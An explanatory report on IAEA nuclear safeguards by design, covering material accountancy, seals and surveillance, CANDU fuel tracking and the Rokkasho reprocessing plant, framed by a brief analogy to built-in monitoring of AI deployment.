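# Safeguards by design in nuclear facilities and built-in monitoring in AI deployment

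## What are nuclear safeguards, and what makes a barrier intrinsic or extrinsic?

Nuclear safeguards are the measures that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body, uses to check that states do not use civilian nuclear material and facilities to make weapons. They are needed because civilian nuclear technology can also produce material for weapons. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can enrich it further for use in a bomb, and a reactor that generates electricity also makes plutonium. *Application of INPRO Methodology to Fast Reactors and Associated Fuel Cycles* (Scherer, Bojja and colleagues) refers to the "inherently dual-use nature" of nuclear energy systems. Artificial intelligence has a similar problem, since a model that finds software flaws for an owner who wants to fix them can find the same flaws for an intruder. In both fields, permitted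 and forbidden uses can look much alike from outside, so someone has to be able to tell them apart.

Building the means of checking into a technology can make it easier to verify how the technology is used. Engineers can plan for inspections from the first drawings of a nuclear plant, an approach the IAEA calls safeguards by design. AI companies can keep a model on their own servers and record how customers use it, and chip makers can build chips that transmit information about themselves. Nuclear specialists have long divided the barriers to weapons-making into intrinsic ones, which come with the technology, and extrinsic ones, which governments and institutions supply. Built-in monitoring has elements of both.

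### How IAEA safeguards work

Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, each member state without nuclear weapons promises not to acquire them and to accept IAEA verification. It then concludes a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the agency, based on the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), and accepts safeguards on all nuclear material in all its peaceful activities. India, Israel and Pakistan have narrower agreements that cover only specified items, and the treaty's five nuclear-weapon states voluntarily offer selected facilities for safeguards. The agency worked in 190 states in 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

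The state must run its own accounting system to measure the nuclear material each facility receives, produces, ships and loses, and must declare the results to the agency. The agency checks these declarations against independent measurements rather than keeping separate accounts. The 1972 template also protects the state by limiting the agency to the minimum information it needs and requiring it to guard industrial secrets and avoid undue interference in the running of a plant.

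The state also gives the agency design information, which describes the facility and its features relevant to safeguards. Until 1992, a state could wait to provide this until 180 days before nuclear material entered a new plant, when much of the building might already be finished. That year the agency's Board of Governors approved a stricter rule, under which states provide early design information as soon as anyone decides to build or to authorise building. Inspectors then check the description on site. According to the IAEA's 2014 guide, *International Safeguards in the Design of Nuclear Reactors*, they may photograph the moulds for the concrete before the builders pour it, and return later with detailed plans to look for anything missing from the drawings. The design information also helps them choose where to take measurements and place cameras.

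Material accountancy, the core of the system, resembles the stocktaking of a warehouse. The agency and the operator divide a facility into material balance areas, zones in which they can measure everything that crosses the boundary and count everything inside. Suppose that such a zone opens the year with 500 kg of plutonium, takes in 2,000 kg and ships 1,900 kg. The books should now show 600 kg. If the annual count finds 597 kg, the difference is "material unaccounted for", or MUF:

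MUF = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − counted stock = (500 + 2,000 − 1,900) − 597 = 3 kg

A processing plant's records can show 3 kg of nuclear material missing even if nobody took it, because instruments have errors and some material lodges in pipes and vessels. The IAEA therefore reports the missing amount with its limits of accuracy. If ordinary measurement error could easily account for 3 kg, inspectors can't tell from that figure whether any material was taken. A state could try to exploit this by taking a small amount from its own stocks and passing the loss off as measurement error, which the IAEA calls "diversion into MUF" (material unaccounted for). The problem is greatest in plants that handle powders or solutions. It is smaller in a typical power reactor, where the fuel stays in sealed assemblies that inspectors can count and identify individually.

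The IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022) defines a significant quantity as roughly the amount of nuclear material with which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. It is 8 kg for plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (20 per cent uranium-235 or more), and 75 kg of uranium-235 in uranium below that level. These figures allow for losses in processing and are not critical masses. The 3 kg in the example is less than half a significant quantity, but a state might also take 8 kg in small amounts over a year, which the IAEA calls protracted diversion.

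How quickly nuclear material could be made into a weapon matters as much as how much of it there is. The IAEA estimates that a state with everything else ready could turn plutonium metal into weapon components in seven to ten days, pure plutonium oxide in one to three weeks, the plutonium in spent fuel in one to three months, and low-enriched uranium in three to twelve months. An annual inventory would be far too late for plutonium metal, so inspectors have to check more often where the material is closer to a weapon. The 1972 template therefore makes "timely detection" the objective, along with deterrence "by the risk of early detection".

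Seals and cameras help inspectors keep track of nuclear material between visits. Once inspectors have measured the contents of a container, they do not need to measure them again if they can show that nobody has opened it. The agency calls this continuity of knowledge, meaning an unbroken record that verified material is still what and where it was. A simple seal is a loop of wire with a uniquely marked body, while an electronic seal monitors a fibre-optic loop and logs each opening and closing. Cameras and unattended radiation detectors, housed so that tampering leaves a trace, record what happens when inspectors are away, and some send their data off-site if the state agrees. Because a seal can break by accident, a broken one does not prove that material is missing, and the agency settles the matter by verifying the material again.

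Inspectors visit the site to compare the operator's records with the state's reports, count and measure a random sample of items, and examine the seals and recordings. Some inspections happen with little or no notice. A state can object to a particular inspector, but if repeated refusals impede inspections, the Director General can take the matter to the Board. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) lists a growing safeguards workload and continuing budget constraints among the agency's difficulties.

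Suspected non-compliance goes to the Board of Governors, which is made up of member states. The Board can call on a state to take urgent action. It can also report to the United Nations Security Council if it finds that the agency is "not able to verify" that no diversion has taken place. Nobody has to prove that a bomb exists or even that material has left the plant. Inspectors have no power to seize plutonium or shut down a reactor, so governments have to act on the warnings that safeguards produce.

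### Intrinsic features and extrinsic measures

Proliferation resistance is the IAEA's broader term for the barriers between a civilian nuclear programme and a bomb. In *Proliferation Resistance for Fast Reactors and Related Fuel Cycles*, Pilat traces the idea to the Acheson–Lilienthal report, a 1946 American government study that suggested it might be possible to "denature" nuclear material, or spoil it for weapons. Pilat judges this to have been too optimistic. The definition now in general use, from an IAEA meeting in Como, Italy, in October 2002, is the "characteristic of a nuclear energy system that impedes" a state from diverting nuclear material, producing it without declaring it, or misusing technology in order to acquire nuclear explosives.

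The verb is "impedes", which is a good deal weaker than "prevents", and the adversary is the state that hosts the plant. Thieves and terrorists fall under nuclear security, a separate subject. Resistance also differs from risk. In the National Research Council's *Proliferation Risk in Nuclear Fuel Cycles* (2011), the summary of an American workshop, the nuclear engineer William Charlton offers a way to keep the two apart. For each path *n* to a bomb, take the likelihood *L* that a state tries it, the probability *P* that it succeeds before anyone detects it in time, and the consequence *C* if it does:

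Risk = Σ *L*ₙ × *P*ₙ × *C*ₙ

Proliferation resistance corresponds most closely to *P*. A country that has a highly resistant reactor but strongly wants a bomb may still pose more risk than one that has a reactor with low resistance and doesn't want a bomb.

The Como meeting also divided the sources of resistance into intrinsic and extrinsic. Extrinsic measures "result from States' decisions and undertakings related to nuclear energy systems". The NPT is a clear example. Its obligations exist because governments accepted them, and a government can withdraw. Other extrinsic measures include agreements between exporters and importers, legal controls on access to technology, arrangements for dealing with violations, and IAEA verification.

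Intrinsic features "result from the technical design of nuclear energy systems". Low-enriched uranium fuel is an uncontroversial example. A state that diverted it would still have to enrich it much further to use it in a weapon, regardless of who governs the state or what agreements it has signed. In a 2021 publication on assessing proliferation resistance, the IAEA repeats its list of such features from 2002. Some make the material less attractive for weapons, some make it harder to remove, and others hinder undeclared production. For example, a reactor core can be designed with so little spare reactivity that it could not run with extra uranium targets inside.

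The IAEA's definition of intrinsic features also includes those "that facilitate the implementation of extrinsic measures". A layout that makes fuel easier to count, or a container that is easy to seal, therefore counts as intrinsic, although the counting and sealing are extrinsic. The distinction is less clear in the National Research Council's summary, which lists difficulty of detection as an intrinsic barrier but notes that it also has extrinsic aspects.

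The IAEA holds that neither intrinsic features nor extrinsic measures are enough on their own. This rule comes from INPRO, a project the agency began in 2001, which helps states judge whether their nuclear systems are sustainable in the long term. *Updating and Enhancing the INPRO Proliferation Resistance Methodology for Better Sustainability Assessments* (Scherer, Ardhammar and colleagues, 2023) compares the 2008 and 2023 versions of the rule. The 2023 version refers to "nuclear" rather than "fissile" material. It also replaces "shall" with "should", because the agency reserves "shall" for its safety standards. In both versions, the two categories are "essential" and neither is sufficient by itself.

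Two of Pilat's scenarios show why. Both involve a fast reactor, which can produce plutonium efficiently. In the first, a state that is still in the NPT secretly places uranium targets in the reactor and removes them once some of the uranium has become plutonium. The main obstacle is the chance that someone notices the targets going in or out, since a state could handle the cost and technical difficulty fairly easily. Design features would do little here without inspections. In the second, the state leaves the treaty and makes plutonium openly. Safeguards then become much less effective because the state no longer cares about detection. But a reactor that physically could not make much weapon-grade plutonium, and that engineers could not easily convert, would still slow it down.

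An intrinsic feature can weaken an extrinsic measure. If a reprocessing plant leaves highly radioactive elements mixed with its plutonium, the product becomes harder to steal and somewhat less attractive to a weapons-maker, but, as Pilat points out, the radiation can also spoil the measurements on which accountancy depends. Drawing on earlier work on diversion paths, the IAEA sensibly concludes that barriers should be judged by whether the agency can still meet its safeguards objectives, since their number does not indicate their strength.

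There is less agreement on how much weight to give intrinsic and extrinsic barriers. Pilat thinks extrinsic measures matter most. The 2021 publication leans the same way. It dropped INPRO's separate requirement on how attractive a country's material and technology are, on the ground that no intrinsic barrier is sufficient without adequate safeguards. Two years later, the revised manual that Scherer and colleagues describe restored the requirement, with a fuller account of what makes a technology or material attractive. Restoring it seems better, because attractiveness helps determine how much inspection a system needs, even if it does not determine whether the system is acceptable.

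### Weights, access and chips

An AI model like those behind today's chatbots consists mainly of its weights, the many numbers it learns in training. Anyone with the weights file and suitable computers can run the model, and change its behaviour by training it further, without asking the developer.

A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access through an API (application programming interface). The customer's software sends a request over the internet, the model runs on the developer's servers, and the customer receives only the answer. The developer can instead publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight. People who run it on their own computers don't have to send anything back to the developer.

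Models run on AI chips, processors that carry out huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Nvidia's graphics processors are the best known. Training a leading model takes many thousands of these chips, which companies house in data centres, large buildings with their own high-capacity power and cooling. Data centres are the part of AI that most resembles a nuclear installation, because an inspector could in principle visit one and count the chips.

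The comparison is weaker for the models themselves. Inspectors can weigh plutonium, which nobody can copy, but anyone with access to a file of model weights can easily copy it without removing the original.

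## How is a nuclear facility designed to be easier to inspect?

Inspectors can weigh and count nuclear material only if they can get at it, which largely depends on the plant's design. Designers decide where the fuel sits, how many doors lead out of the room and whether a crane will block a camera's view. Safeguards by design means thinking about inspection while these choices are still open. Whitlock (2024), in *Basic Principles of Safeguards by Design*, contrasts building safeguards into a system with building them around it afterwards.

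### Talking while the design can still change

A state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement already has to send the IAEA design information as soon as anyone decides to build. That can still be late for the designer, because a buyer often chooses a reactor that a vendor has already developed. In its 2014 guide for reactor designers, the IAEA also estimates that a project may have committed as much as 70 per cent of its design and construction costs by the end of the conceptual stage. Sevini, Peerani and colleagues, in *Development of IAEA High Level Guidelines for Designers and Operators*, similarly criticise the agency's 1972 template, under which the information is due "as early as possible" before nuclear material arrives. They consider this too late to avoid reworking a frozen design.

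The state has a legal duty to supply design information, which it does by completing a questionnaire about the plant's power, fuel and storage, and the routes that nuclear material follows. Safeguards by design is voluntary, with no required form or deadline. The IAEA describes it as "at its core a dialogue, not a set of specifications", and a designer can approach the agency about a reactor that nobody has ordered. Whitlock stresses that the practice neither replaces the state's duty nor adds to it.

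Mayhew (2024), in *Safeguards by Design and Advanced Reactors*, points out that the IAEA can encourage safeguards by design but cannot enforce it, which leaves industry to carry it out. Regulators and customers, however, can require it. The IAEA asks on its website that regulators include safeguards in pre-licensing discussions and that customers include them when they buy. Either step could make a voluntary practice a condition of a licence or contract without changing the state's agreement with the agency.

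The participants in safeguards by design include the IAEA, the designer, the vendor, the project manager, the future operator and the host country's safeguards authority, which is the official channel to the IAEA. Operators want inspections to interrupt their work as little as possible, vendors want a reactor they can sell where safeguards are compulsory, and the IAEA wants to save inspectors' time. The designer and the operator may be in different countries and answer to different authorities, so a vendor may have to start before anyone knows which country's authority will be in charge.

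At the conceptual stage, the designer describes the plant, and the agency looks for features that matter to safeguards and suggests possible measures. During basic design, the agency proposes the boundaries of the material balance areas and where it will take measurements, and the designer checks that the safeguards equipment will have space and power. Once the detailed drawings are ready, everyone reviews them, confirms that the equipment will work as intended, and prepares the questionnaire.

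If builders depart from the drawings, they should check that the change has not weakened a safeguards measure. The IAEA can test its instruments before any nuclear material enters the plant, then use the first delivery to calibrate them. Designers can also plan for the plant's closure by helping the agency list the equipment the plant cannot run without. Inspectors later use that list to confirm that a closed plant can no longer run. Because staff change over such a long project, the IAEA suggests that the project manager keep all the safeguards documents in one shared file.

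The IAEA has published a series of design guides, starting with a general volume in 2013. By 2019 it had added guides for reactors, fuel fabrication, uranium conversion, spent fuel, reprocessing and enrichment. Whitlock's *Safeguards by Design* (2022) describes these seven volumes, and *International safeguards in the design of radioactive waste management programmes* (2025) extended the series to waste. The guides cannot prescribe one correct design, because the agency adapts its measures to each state and might use different ones for the same reactor in two countries. Before the layout exists, the agency cannot tell a designer exactly where a camera will go, but it can say that the camera will need good light and which activities it will have to cover.

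### Making room for equipment and changing the plant

Whitlock distinguishes a simple kind of safeguards by design from a more complex one. In the simple kind, the designer makes room for the agency's equipment by adding wall brackets for cameras, conduits for cables, openings to run the cables through walls, cabinets for electronics and points where inspectors can attach seals. These changes cost little at the design stage but far more once the building is finished.

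Safeguards equipment depends on small design details. A seal is useless if someone can unscrew the ring it hangs from, so in its guide to spent fuel facilities the IAEA asks for attachment points that are part of the structure and that nobody can remove without detection. Equipment cabinets need protection from heat and damp, and their power has to stay on when the operator cuts the electricity for maintenance. The agency also wants its cables and switches labeled in English and the local language, because a technician who unplugs the wrong cable leaves a gap in the record that inspectors then have to investigate.

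The more complex kind changes the plant itself. Designers may alter the form of the nuclear material, the way it moves, its containers or the layout of the building to make diversion harder or verification easier. One example is the pool in which a reactor's spent fuel cools. Spent fuel under water gives off a faint blue light called the Cerenkov glow. Inspectors look for it through a special viewer to confirm that an assembly is really spent fuel, and they have to stand directly above each assembly for this check. The IAEA therefore recommends storing the fuel in a single layer with nothing overhanging it, keeping the water clear, routing the returning cooling water so that it does not disturb the view, and using lamps whose light does not overlap with the glow.

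A facility's layout can also reduce how much inspectors have to check. Counting a power reactor's fuel assemblies is not enough if the operator can take them apart on site to replace faulty fuel pins. The IAEA advises designers to put this work in a clearly separate area, so that inspectors can watch it more closely and still count whole assemblies elsewhere.

In one of Whitlock's hypothetical cases, the operator of a fuel factory plans to demolish an old building and learns that the waste will meet the safety rules but contain enough uranium to stay under safeguards indefinitely. The operator works with the agency and the national authority to develop a different process that leaves a lower concentration of uranium in the waste. The agency can verify this concentration, and safeguards on the waste can then end.

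Making diversion harder can make verification harder too. Some designers of small reactors want to seal the core for many years, which would give a state few chances to remove fuel but would also give inspectors, who normally verify each core about once a year, few chances to look inside. A core that runs for so long also needs a lot of excess reactivity at the start, and absorbers to hold it down. The IAEA warns that a state might be able to irradiate uranium targets in such a core to make plutonium without any telltale change in how it runs. It suggests verifying before start-up that nobody can insert or remove targets, and then relying on seals and surveillance.

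A wall bracket for a camera is useful only if the agency installs the camera and somebody examines the recordings. Similarly, a storage rack that gives inspectors a clear view helps only if they come to look. But a container that is difficult to open remains so even if no inspector ever visits.

### Instruments that work while inspectors are away

Unattended monitoring uses cameras and radiation detectors that record between inspections. These devices can trigger one another, so a detector that senses moving fuel can set off a camera. The agency's surveillance systems also store their own data and have backup batteries.

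Remote data transmission saves inspectors some trips. The IAEA can learn of a failed camera straight away instead of at the next inspection, and it can plan visits around what the data show. However, it warns designers that it may want a few working days to review each set of data before the operator handles the fuel again, so the plant may need extra storage where the fuel can wait.

Some operators also report their stocks through an "inventory mailbox", which may be a locked box on the site or an email address that the agency controls. Each declaration carries a time stamp, and the operator cannot withdraw it. Inspectors can then arrive at short notice and compare the plant's stocks with a declaration the operator made before knowing they would come.

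The IAEA and the operator can also share equipment. A plant already has instruments to run its process, and a second set for inspectors costs money and takes up space. In some plants, sharing may be the only practical way to see the fuel. Some reactors are cooled by liquid sodium, which is opaque, so inspectors cannot see the fuel through it as they would through water and might need the operator's viewing system. But the operator could then influence the evidence about its own conduct, so the IAEA allows joint use only if it can assure itself that the data are authentic and keeps its right to make independent measurements. The head of its safeguards department, or a delegate, must approve each arrangement.

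The agency uses "authentication" to mean assurance that information comes from a known sensor and that nobody has altered, removed or replaced the information. This matters for all unattended equipment, because the host state controls the building, the electricity and most of the cables. Some of the protection is physical, such as the seals inspectors put on the junction boxes where cables meet. Sevini and colleagues recommend laying the cables during construction, partly so that inspectors can watch the work and check that the cables are intact.

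Data sent over a network also need mathematical protection, commonly a digital signature. The device uses a secret key stored inside it to compute a code from each recording. The recipient checks the code, and the check fails if anyone has changed any part of the recording. Numbering and time-stamping the recordings helps to reveal gaps and old recordings that someone has sent again.

A valid signature shows which device made a recording, but the scene it recorded may have been staged. Someone could put a photograph in front of a camera or a radioactive source beside a detector, and the device would still sign the recording. Inspectors guard against this by sealing the equipment and by comparing readings from instruments that work on different physical principles, because a photograph placed in front of a camera will not change a radiation detector's reading.

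### Following a fuel bundle through a CANDU reactor

CANDU reactors, a Canadian design, show why some plants need built-in instruments. Most power reactors shut down to refuel, typically every 12 to 18 months, and inspectors can attend, check the fuel, and reseal the core. A CANDU reactor refuels while it is running. Its fuel bundles, each about half a metre long, lie end to end in horizontal channels. One machine pushes fresh bundles into a channel while another collects used ones at the far end. This happens too often for inspectors to attend every time or to keep the core sealed.

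Inspectors cannot follow the used fuel themselves, because it remains out of reach until it arrives in the spent fuel bay, a deep pool of water. According to Whitlock, the IAEA and Canadian researchers developed instruments from the late 1970s to monitor the fuel before it reaches the bay, and these instruments became part of the standard design.

Fresh fuel bundles are easy to check because inspectors can count them in the store, read their identification numbers and measure their radiation. When the refuelling machine removes a used bundle from the core, a core discharge monitor detects the bundle's intense radiation. On its way to the spent fuel bay, the bundle passes a bundle counter, which registers it using radiation detectors. In the bay, inspectors can count the bundles and check for the glow of spent fuel, while cameras record anyone taking fuel away.

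The operator keeps its own log of every refuelling, and the state reports the totals to the agency. These records should fit together:

Bundles leaving the core = bundles passing the counter + bundles still on the way

Bay stock at the end = bay stock at the start + bundles arriving − bundles shipped out

The invented figures below cover five cases in which the operator reports shipping nothing out of the bay. The first column gives the number of used bundles the operator reports moving into the bay, and the second gives the discharge monitor's signal, simplified to a count.

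| Operator's log | Discharge monitor | Bundle counter | Increase in bay stock | What inspectors would want to know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | The records agree |
| 8 | 8 | 6 | 6 | Are two bundles still in the machine, or did they leave by another route? |
| 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | Did someone unload fuel secretly, or did the monitor give a false signal? |
| 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 | Did the monitor fail, or did the bundles come from somewhere other than the core? |
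| 8 | 8 | 8 | 7 | Did someone miscount, or take a bundle out of the bay? |

None of these mismatches would prove diversion, so inspectors would look at the camera recordings, the condition of the instruments and the operator's records, and might count the fuel again. But they would have a clearer question to answer than if a few kilograms of plutonium powder were missing, because they can count bundles one by one.

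Totals can also match when fuel is missing. A state could replace a bundle with a dummy, falsify the log, or borrow fuel from another site for the day of the inspection. Radiation checks help detect dummies, which do not glow or set off the counter. The agency can guard against borrowing by inspecting several sites at the same time. Because the bundles are small, a state would have to take many of them to collect a useful amount of plutonium, but each one is easier to hide than a full-sized fuel assembly.

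The design of a spent fuel bay affects how much work inspectors face if surveillance fails. Operators often stack used bundles in layers, which hides the lower ones, and checking those again would mean moving a great deal of radioactive fuel. For reactors that refuel while running, the IAEA suggests dividing the stored fuel into several sealed enclosures, so that inspectors may not have to verify the whole bay again after a surveillance failure.

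### Sealing spent fuel in dry storage

After some years in water, spent fuel can be moved to heavily shielded containers that stand in the open or in a simple building. Inspectors cannot easily see or measure the fuel once a container is closed, so they verify it first and rely on seals and surveillance afterward.

In another of Whitlock's hypothetical cases, an operator buying such a store tells bidders that they must consider safeguards. One supplier discusses the IAEA's needs with the agency, the operator and the national authority before completing its bid. Its containers have places where inspectors can quickly attach, check and replace seals. One of the seals also shows whether anyone has moved the container. A seal on the lid alone would reveal an attempt to open it, but not the removal of the whole container.

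For fuel that is difficult to reach or measure, the IAEA recommends covering every plausible removal route with at least two devices that do not share a weakness, such as a seal and a camera. If the camera loses power, the seal can still show that nobody opened the container. If both fail, the agency may have to verify the contents again, and the operator may have to move or open containers it had hoped to leave undisturbed.

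The agency can formally designate a fuel store as "difficult to access" only if the fuel is hard to reach and any attempt to reach it is easy to detect, so thick concrete alone is not enough. Inspectors also need to see the site before the builders pour the concrete, to rule out a hidden tunnel underneath.

### Finding out what will be hard to inspect

Designers of a standard reactor can largely rely on what inspectors already do at reactors of the same type. A new kind of reactor needs an assessment of its safeguardability, meaning how easily the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) could place it under effective and efficient safeguards. The IAEA's *Options to Enhance Proliferation Resistance of Innovative Small and Medium Sized Reactors* (2014) includes an example procedure to support this assessment and a template for the required design information. The agency's reactor guide of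 the same year includes screening questions from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, an American research centre.

The designers first choose a comparison design, which would normally be a type of plant that the agency already knows how to inspect. They then answer four main questions, with fifteen more detailed ones beneath them:

- Does the new design create or change routes by which someone could remove nuclear material?
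- Does it make the design information harder for inspectors to check?
- Does it make it harder to verify that nobody has diverted material?
- Does it create or change ways to misuse the plant, or make misuse harder to detect?

A "yes" marks a problem to raise with the agency. The designers may be able to change the plant, or the agency may need a new way to inspect it. A "no" means only that the new design is no worse than the old one. If inspectors already struggle with the old design, the new one can get a "no" on every question and still be hard to inspect.

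Sevini and colleagues describe a numerical method that rates features such as access to the core and combines the ratings by weighted multiplication. Multiplying makes it harder for high ratings to offset a low one. For example, ratings of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 average about 0.63, but their unweighted product is about 0.08. Still, the screening questions are probably more useful to a designer, because a low score alone doesn't show what to change.

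In a fuller assessment, analysts take the position of a state that wants to cheat. They list how it could remove nuclear material or make it secretly, how it might conceal each attempt, and which seal, camera, measurement or inspection would expose it. If no measure covers a route, the design or the planned inspections need to change. The IAEA places this work in the basic design stage, when the designers know roughly where the fuel will go but can still move walls.

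Such an analysis can identify several safeguards problems in molten salt reactors. In some designs, the fuel is dissolved in hot liquid salt. Compared with an ordinary water-cooled reactor, the answer to the first question is "yes", because the fuel no longer consists of separate items and someone could draw off part of it. The answer to the third is also "yes", because inspectors have no assemblies to count at the annual inventory. In 2014 the IAEA expected these reactors to need flow monitors, more accurate measurements and closer surveillance, and noted that most of the instruments did not yet exist. Whitlock's hypothetical designer of a small molten salt reactor starts talking to the agency before applying for a licence, which leaves time to develop the instruments alongside the prototype.

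## How well has designing for inspection worked?

Safeguards by design has had its longest trial at Rokkasho in northern Japan, where Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited (JNFL) is building a commercial reprocessing plant. The plant will cut up spent reactor fuel, dissolve it in acid and separate out the plutonium. For much of the process, the plutonium flows in liquid through pipes and tanks behind heavy shielding, so inspectors cannot count it as they count fuel assemblies. Whitlock describes Rokkasho as the first commercial-scale reprocessing plant in a state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an early example of safeguards by design.

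### Planning for inspectors at Rokkasho

The IAEA had already learned at Tokai, Japan's smaller reprocessing plant, how difficult it can be to add safeguards to a finished plant. Tokai began operating in 1978, and the agency had little or no say in its design. *Designing and Operating for Safeguards* (Johnson and Ehinger, 2010) reports that the first safeguards equipment added there was unusable or inadequate. The IAEA also wanted an unattended system for taking samples, but concluded that installing one after construction would be too intrusive and expensive.

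Work on safeguards for Rokkasho began in 1987. Construction started in 1993, according to World Nuclear News' *Regulator confirms safety of Japanese reprocessing plant*. In between, more than 50 specialists from five countries, the IAEA and the European Commission met in a forum called LASCAR, which Japan largely funded. They recommended early design information, more frequent accounting, unattended instruments and an on-site laboratory.

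The result was more than 50 measuring and monitoring systems and about 70 cameras, which *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009) describes in detail. Twelve wall-mounted cameras cover the fuel storage ponds, and six more are underwater. Detectors in the unloading canals measure both neutrons and gamma rays. Spent fuel gives off both, while used metal parts from a reactor give off only gamma rays, so inspectors can tell the two apart and see which way the fuel is going. Further along, combined cameras and detectors record each fuel assembly on its way to the cutting machine. Other instruments estimate the plutonium in the waste by counting neutrons from curium, another element in spent fuel, and applying the on-site laboratory's ratio of curium to plutonium. Japan and the IAEA began running that laboratory jointly in 2005, according to Japan's Nuclear Regulation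 Authority.

The IAEA, the Japanese government and JNFL shared the cost, and other countries supported much of the development. Ehinger and Johnson call the equipment a large financial burden but give no total. The budget of Japan's Nuclear Material Control Center, which carries out safeguards inspections and analyses samples, gives some idea of the scale. Its *Human and Financial Resources* lists 160 staff and an annual budget of 30 million US dollars across its offices in Tokyo, Tokai and Rokkasho. Electricity customers pay for the plant's delays. APLN's *Rokkasho Redux* explains that utilities owe a reprocessing fee every year whether or not the plant runs.

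The IAEA started in 1987 but had less influence than one might expect. It received preliminary design information very early, but JNFL's contracts made changes difficult, and the agency could not yet say what it needed. Most of the instruments it later shared with the operator or the state had few or no features for proving that their data were genuine, and adding these features afterwards raised the cost significantly. The agency also started much too late on its system for collecting and evaluating data. JNFL then had to make costly changes to the format of its declarations and the way it sent them.

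Even careful testing did not catch every problem. The plant first measures plutonium accurately in a tank of dissolved fuel, and the Japanese built an exact copy of this tank to study beforehand. The tank's instruments calculate the liquid's level from the pressure needed to blow air through tubes. During commissioning, engineers found that air was collecting under sheaths around the tubes and making the readings wrong. JNFL had to cut the sheaths away, which took a lot of money and time.

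Whitlock presents Rokkasho as a success for collaboration, while Ehinger and Johnson stress how much was added late. Inspectors got far more at Rokkasho than they had at Tokai, but the IAEA has to know what it wants early enough to affect the contracts.

The Rokkasho plant has still not entered commercial operation. World Nuclear News gives 1997 as the original completion date, and in September 2026 nuclear-news' *Japan aims to increase its reliance on nuclear power, but headwinds remain* reported that completion had been postponed repeatedly. JNFL ran tests with real spent fuel from 2006, which gave the safeguards equipment some use, but the system has never handled the full flow of plutonium it was designed for. Ehinger and Johnson wrote in 2009 of the "anticipated success" of safeguards at Rokkasho, but commercial operation has yet to test that expectation.

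### Why measuring the plutonium is not enough

Rokkasho needs so many instruments because accountancy alone could not reliably reveal the loss of one bomb's worth of plutonium. The plant is meant to process 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. If 0.9 per cent of that is plutonium, the annual flow is:

800,000 kg × 0.009 = 7,200 kg

The IAEA has long expected a measurement error of 1 per cent when it closes a plutonium balance at a reprocessing plant. For a plant that processes 7,200 kg of plutonium a year, that gives a standard deviation, or typical error, of 72 kg in the year's "material unaccounted for".

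Inspectors then have to decide how large a discrepancy should raise an alarm. If they want an honest plant to set it off only 5 per cent of the time, the alarm level must be 1.645 standard deviations above zero. If they also want a 95 per cent chance of catching a real loss, that loss must be another 1.645 standard deviations larger. The smallest loss they can reliably detect is therefore:

(1.645 + 1.645) × 72 kg ≈ 3.3 × 72 kg ≈ 240 kg

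This is 30 significant quantities. Halving the measurement error would only lower the threshold to 15 significant quantities. Detecting the loss of one significant quantity (8 kg) in a year would require an error of about 0.03 per cent of the flow, about a thirtieth of the assumed figure.

Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made this argument in a 1990 paper for the Nuclear Control Institute, an American group critical of plutonium fuel, and reached about the same threshold. The arithmetic is hard to fault, and replies to the argument concern what else inspectors can do.

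One option is to balance the plutonium accounts more often. Less plutonium passes through the plant in a month than in a year, so a 1 per cent error amounts to fewer kilograms. The table divides the annual flow evenly between periods. Its last column adds a hypothetical error of 3 kg each time the operator measures the plutonium inside the plant, at the start and end of each period.

| Balance period | Plutonium processed | 1% error | Detectable loss, perfect stocktaking | Detectable loss, 3 kg stocktaking error |
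|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 7,200 kg | 72 kg | 240 kg | 240 kg |
| One month | 600 kg | 6 kg | 20 kg | 24 kg |
| Ten days | 200 kg | 2 kg | 7 kg | 15 kg |

Stocktaking in a running plant is far from perfect, because some of the plutonium is in columns and evaporators where nobody can measure it directly. JNFL built scale models of this equipment to learn how to estimate the contents. With perfect stocktaking, a ten-day balance could reveal the sudden loss of a single significant quantity. The IAEA did adopt checks about every ten days at Rokkasho, partly because the plant's automatic sampling system could not take enough samples at once for a monthly check.

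Shorter periods help much less against a slow diversion. A state that took 8 kg evenly over a year would remove only about 0.2 kg in each ten-day period. Inspectors can add the periods together, but the gain depends on the kind of measurement error. If the errors are random, they partly cancel, and the combined error for 36 periods is 2 kg × √36 = 12 kg. The detectable loss is then about 40 kg, or five significant quantities. If one badly calibrated instrument causes the same 1 per cent error every time, the errors don't cancel and the threshold goes back to 240 kg. More frequent tests also produce more false alarms. If each test had a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, 36 tests would produce nearly two a year at a plant with no diversion, unless inspectors raised the alarm level and accepted a larger undetected loss.

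Greenpeace's *New Japanese plutonium plant to increase proliferation risk* (2002) warned that a state could divert tens of kilograms a year from Rokkasho without detection. That is a fair estimate for accountancy alone. Ehinger and Johnson write that specialists had always recognised that the available measurements could not statistically detect the diversion of one significant quantity from a commercial-scale plant. The IAEA therefore added measures to check that JNFL was operating the plant as declared.

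Process monitoring is the most important of these. Instruments record the level, density and temperature of the liquid in each tank. If 500 litres leave one tank but don't arrive in the next, the discrepancy needs an explanation. The IAEA judged that just under 100 of Rokkasho's vessels mattered for safeguards, and helped calibrate them. Inspectors had tried a simpler version at a small German plant in Karlsruhe, where they followed 25 tanks on paper charts. The charts belonged to the operator, but faking a transfer would have meant falsifying several of them consistently.

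Process monitoring makes diversion harder to hide, and it doesn't depend on finding a small difference between two large totals. However, it works only if inspectors know about all the pipes. At Rokkasho, they traced the critical ones before the builders closed the shielded rooms, and used a laser scanner to record the layout for later comparison. Process monitoring also gives no figure comparable to Miller's 240 kg. Ehinger and Johnson do not estimate how likely the whole system is to catch a given diversion, and they consider well-trained inspectors in the plant more valuable than any of the equipment. Miller's calculation shows why accountancy is not enough, but engineers can only judge whether the additional measures close the gap, and nobody can check that judgement against a record of full operation.

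### What early design saves

The usual economic argument for safeguards by design is that changes cost less before a plant is built. Whitlock gives no figures for this, and the Rokkasho accounts describe expensive changes but don't give figures either.

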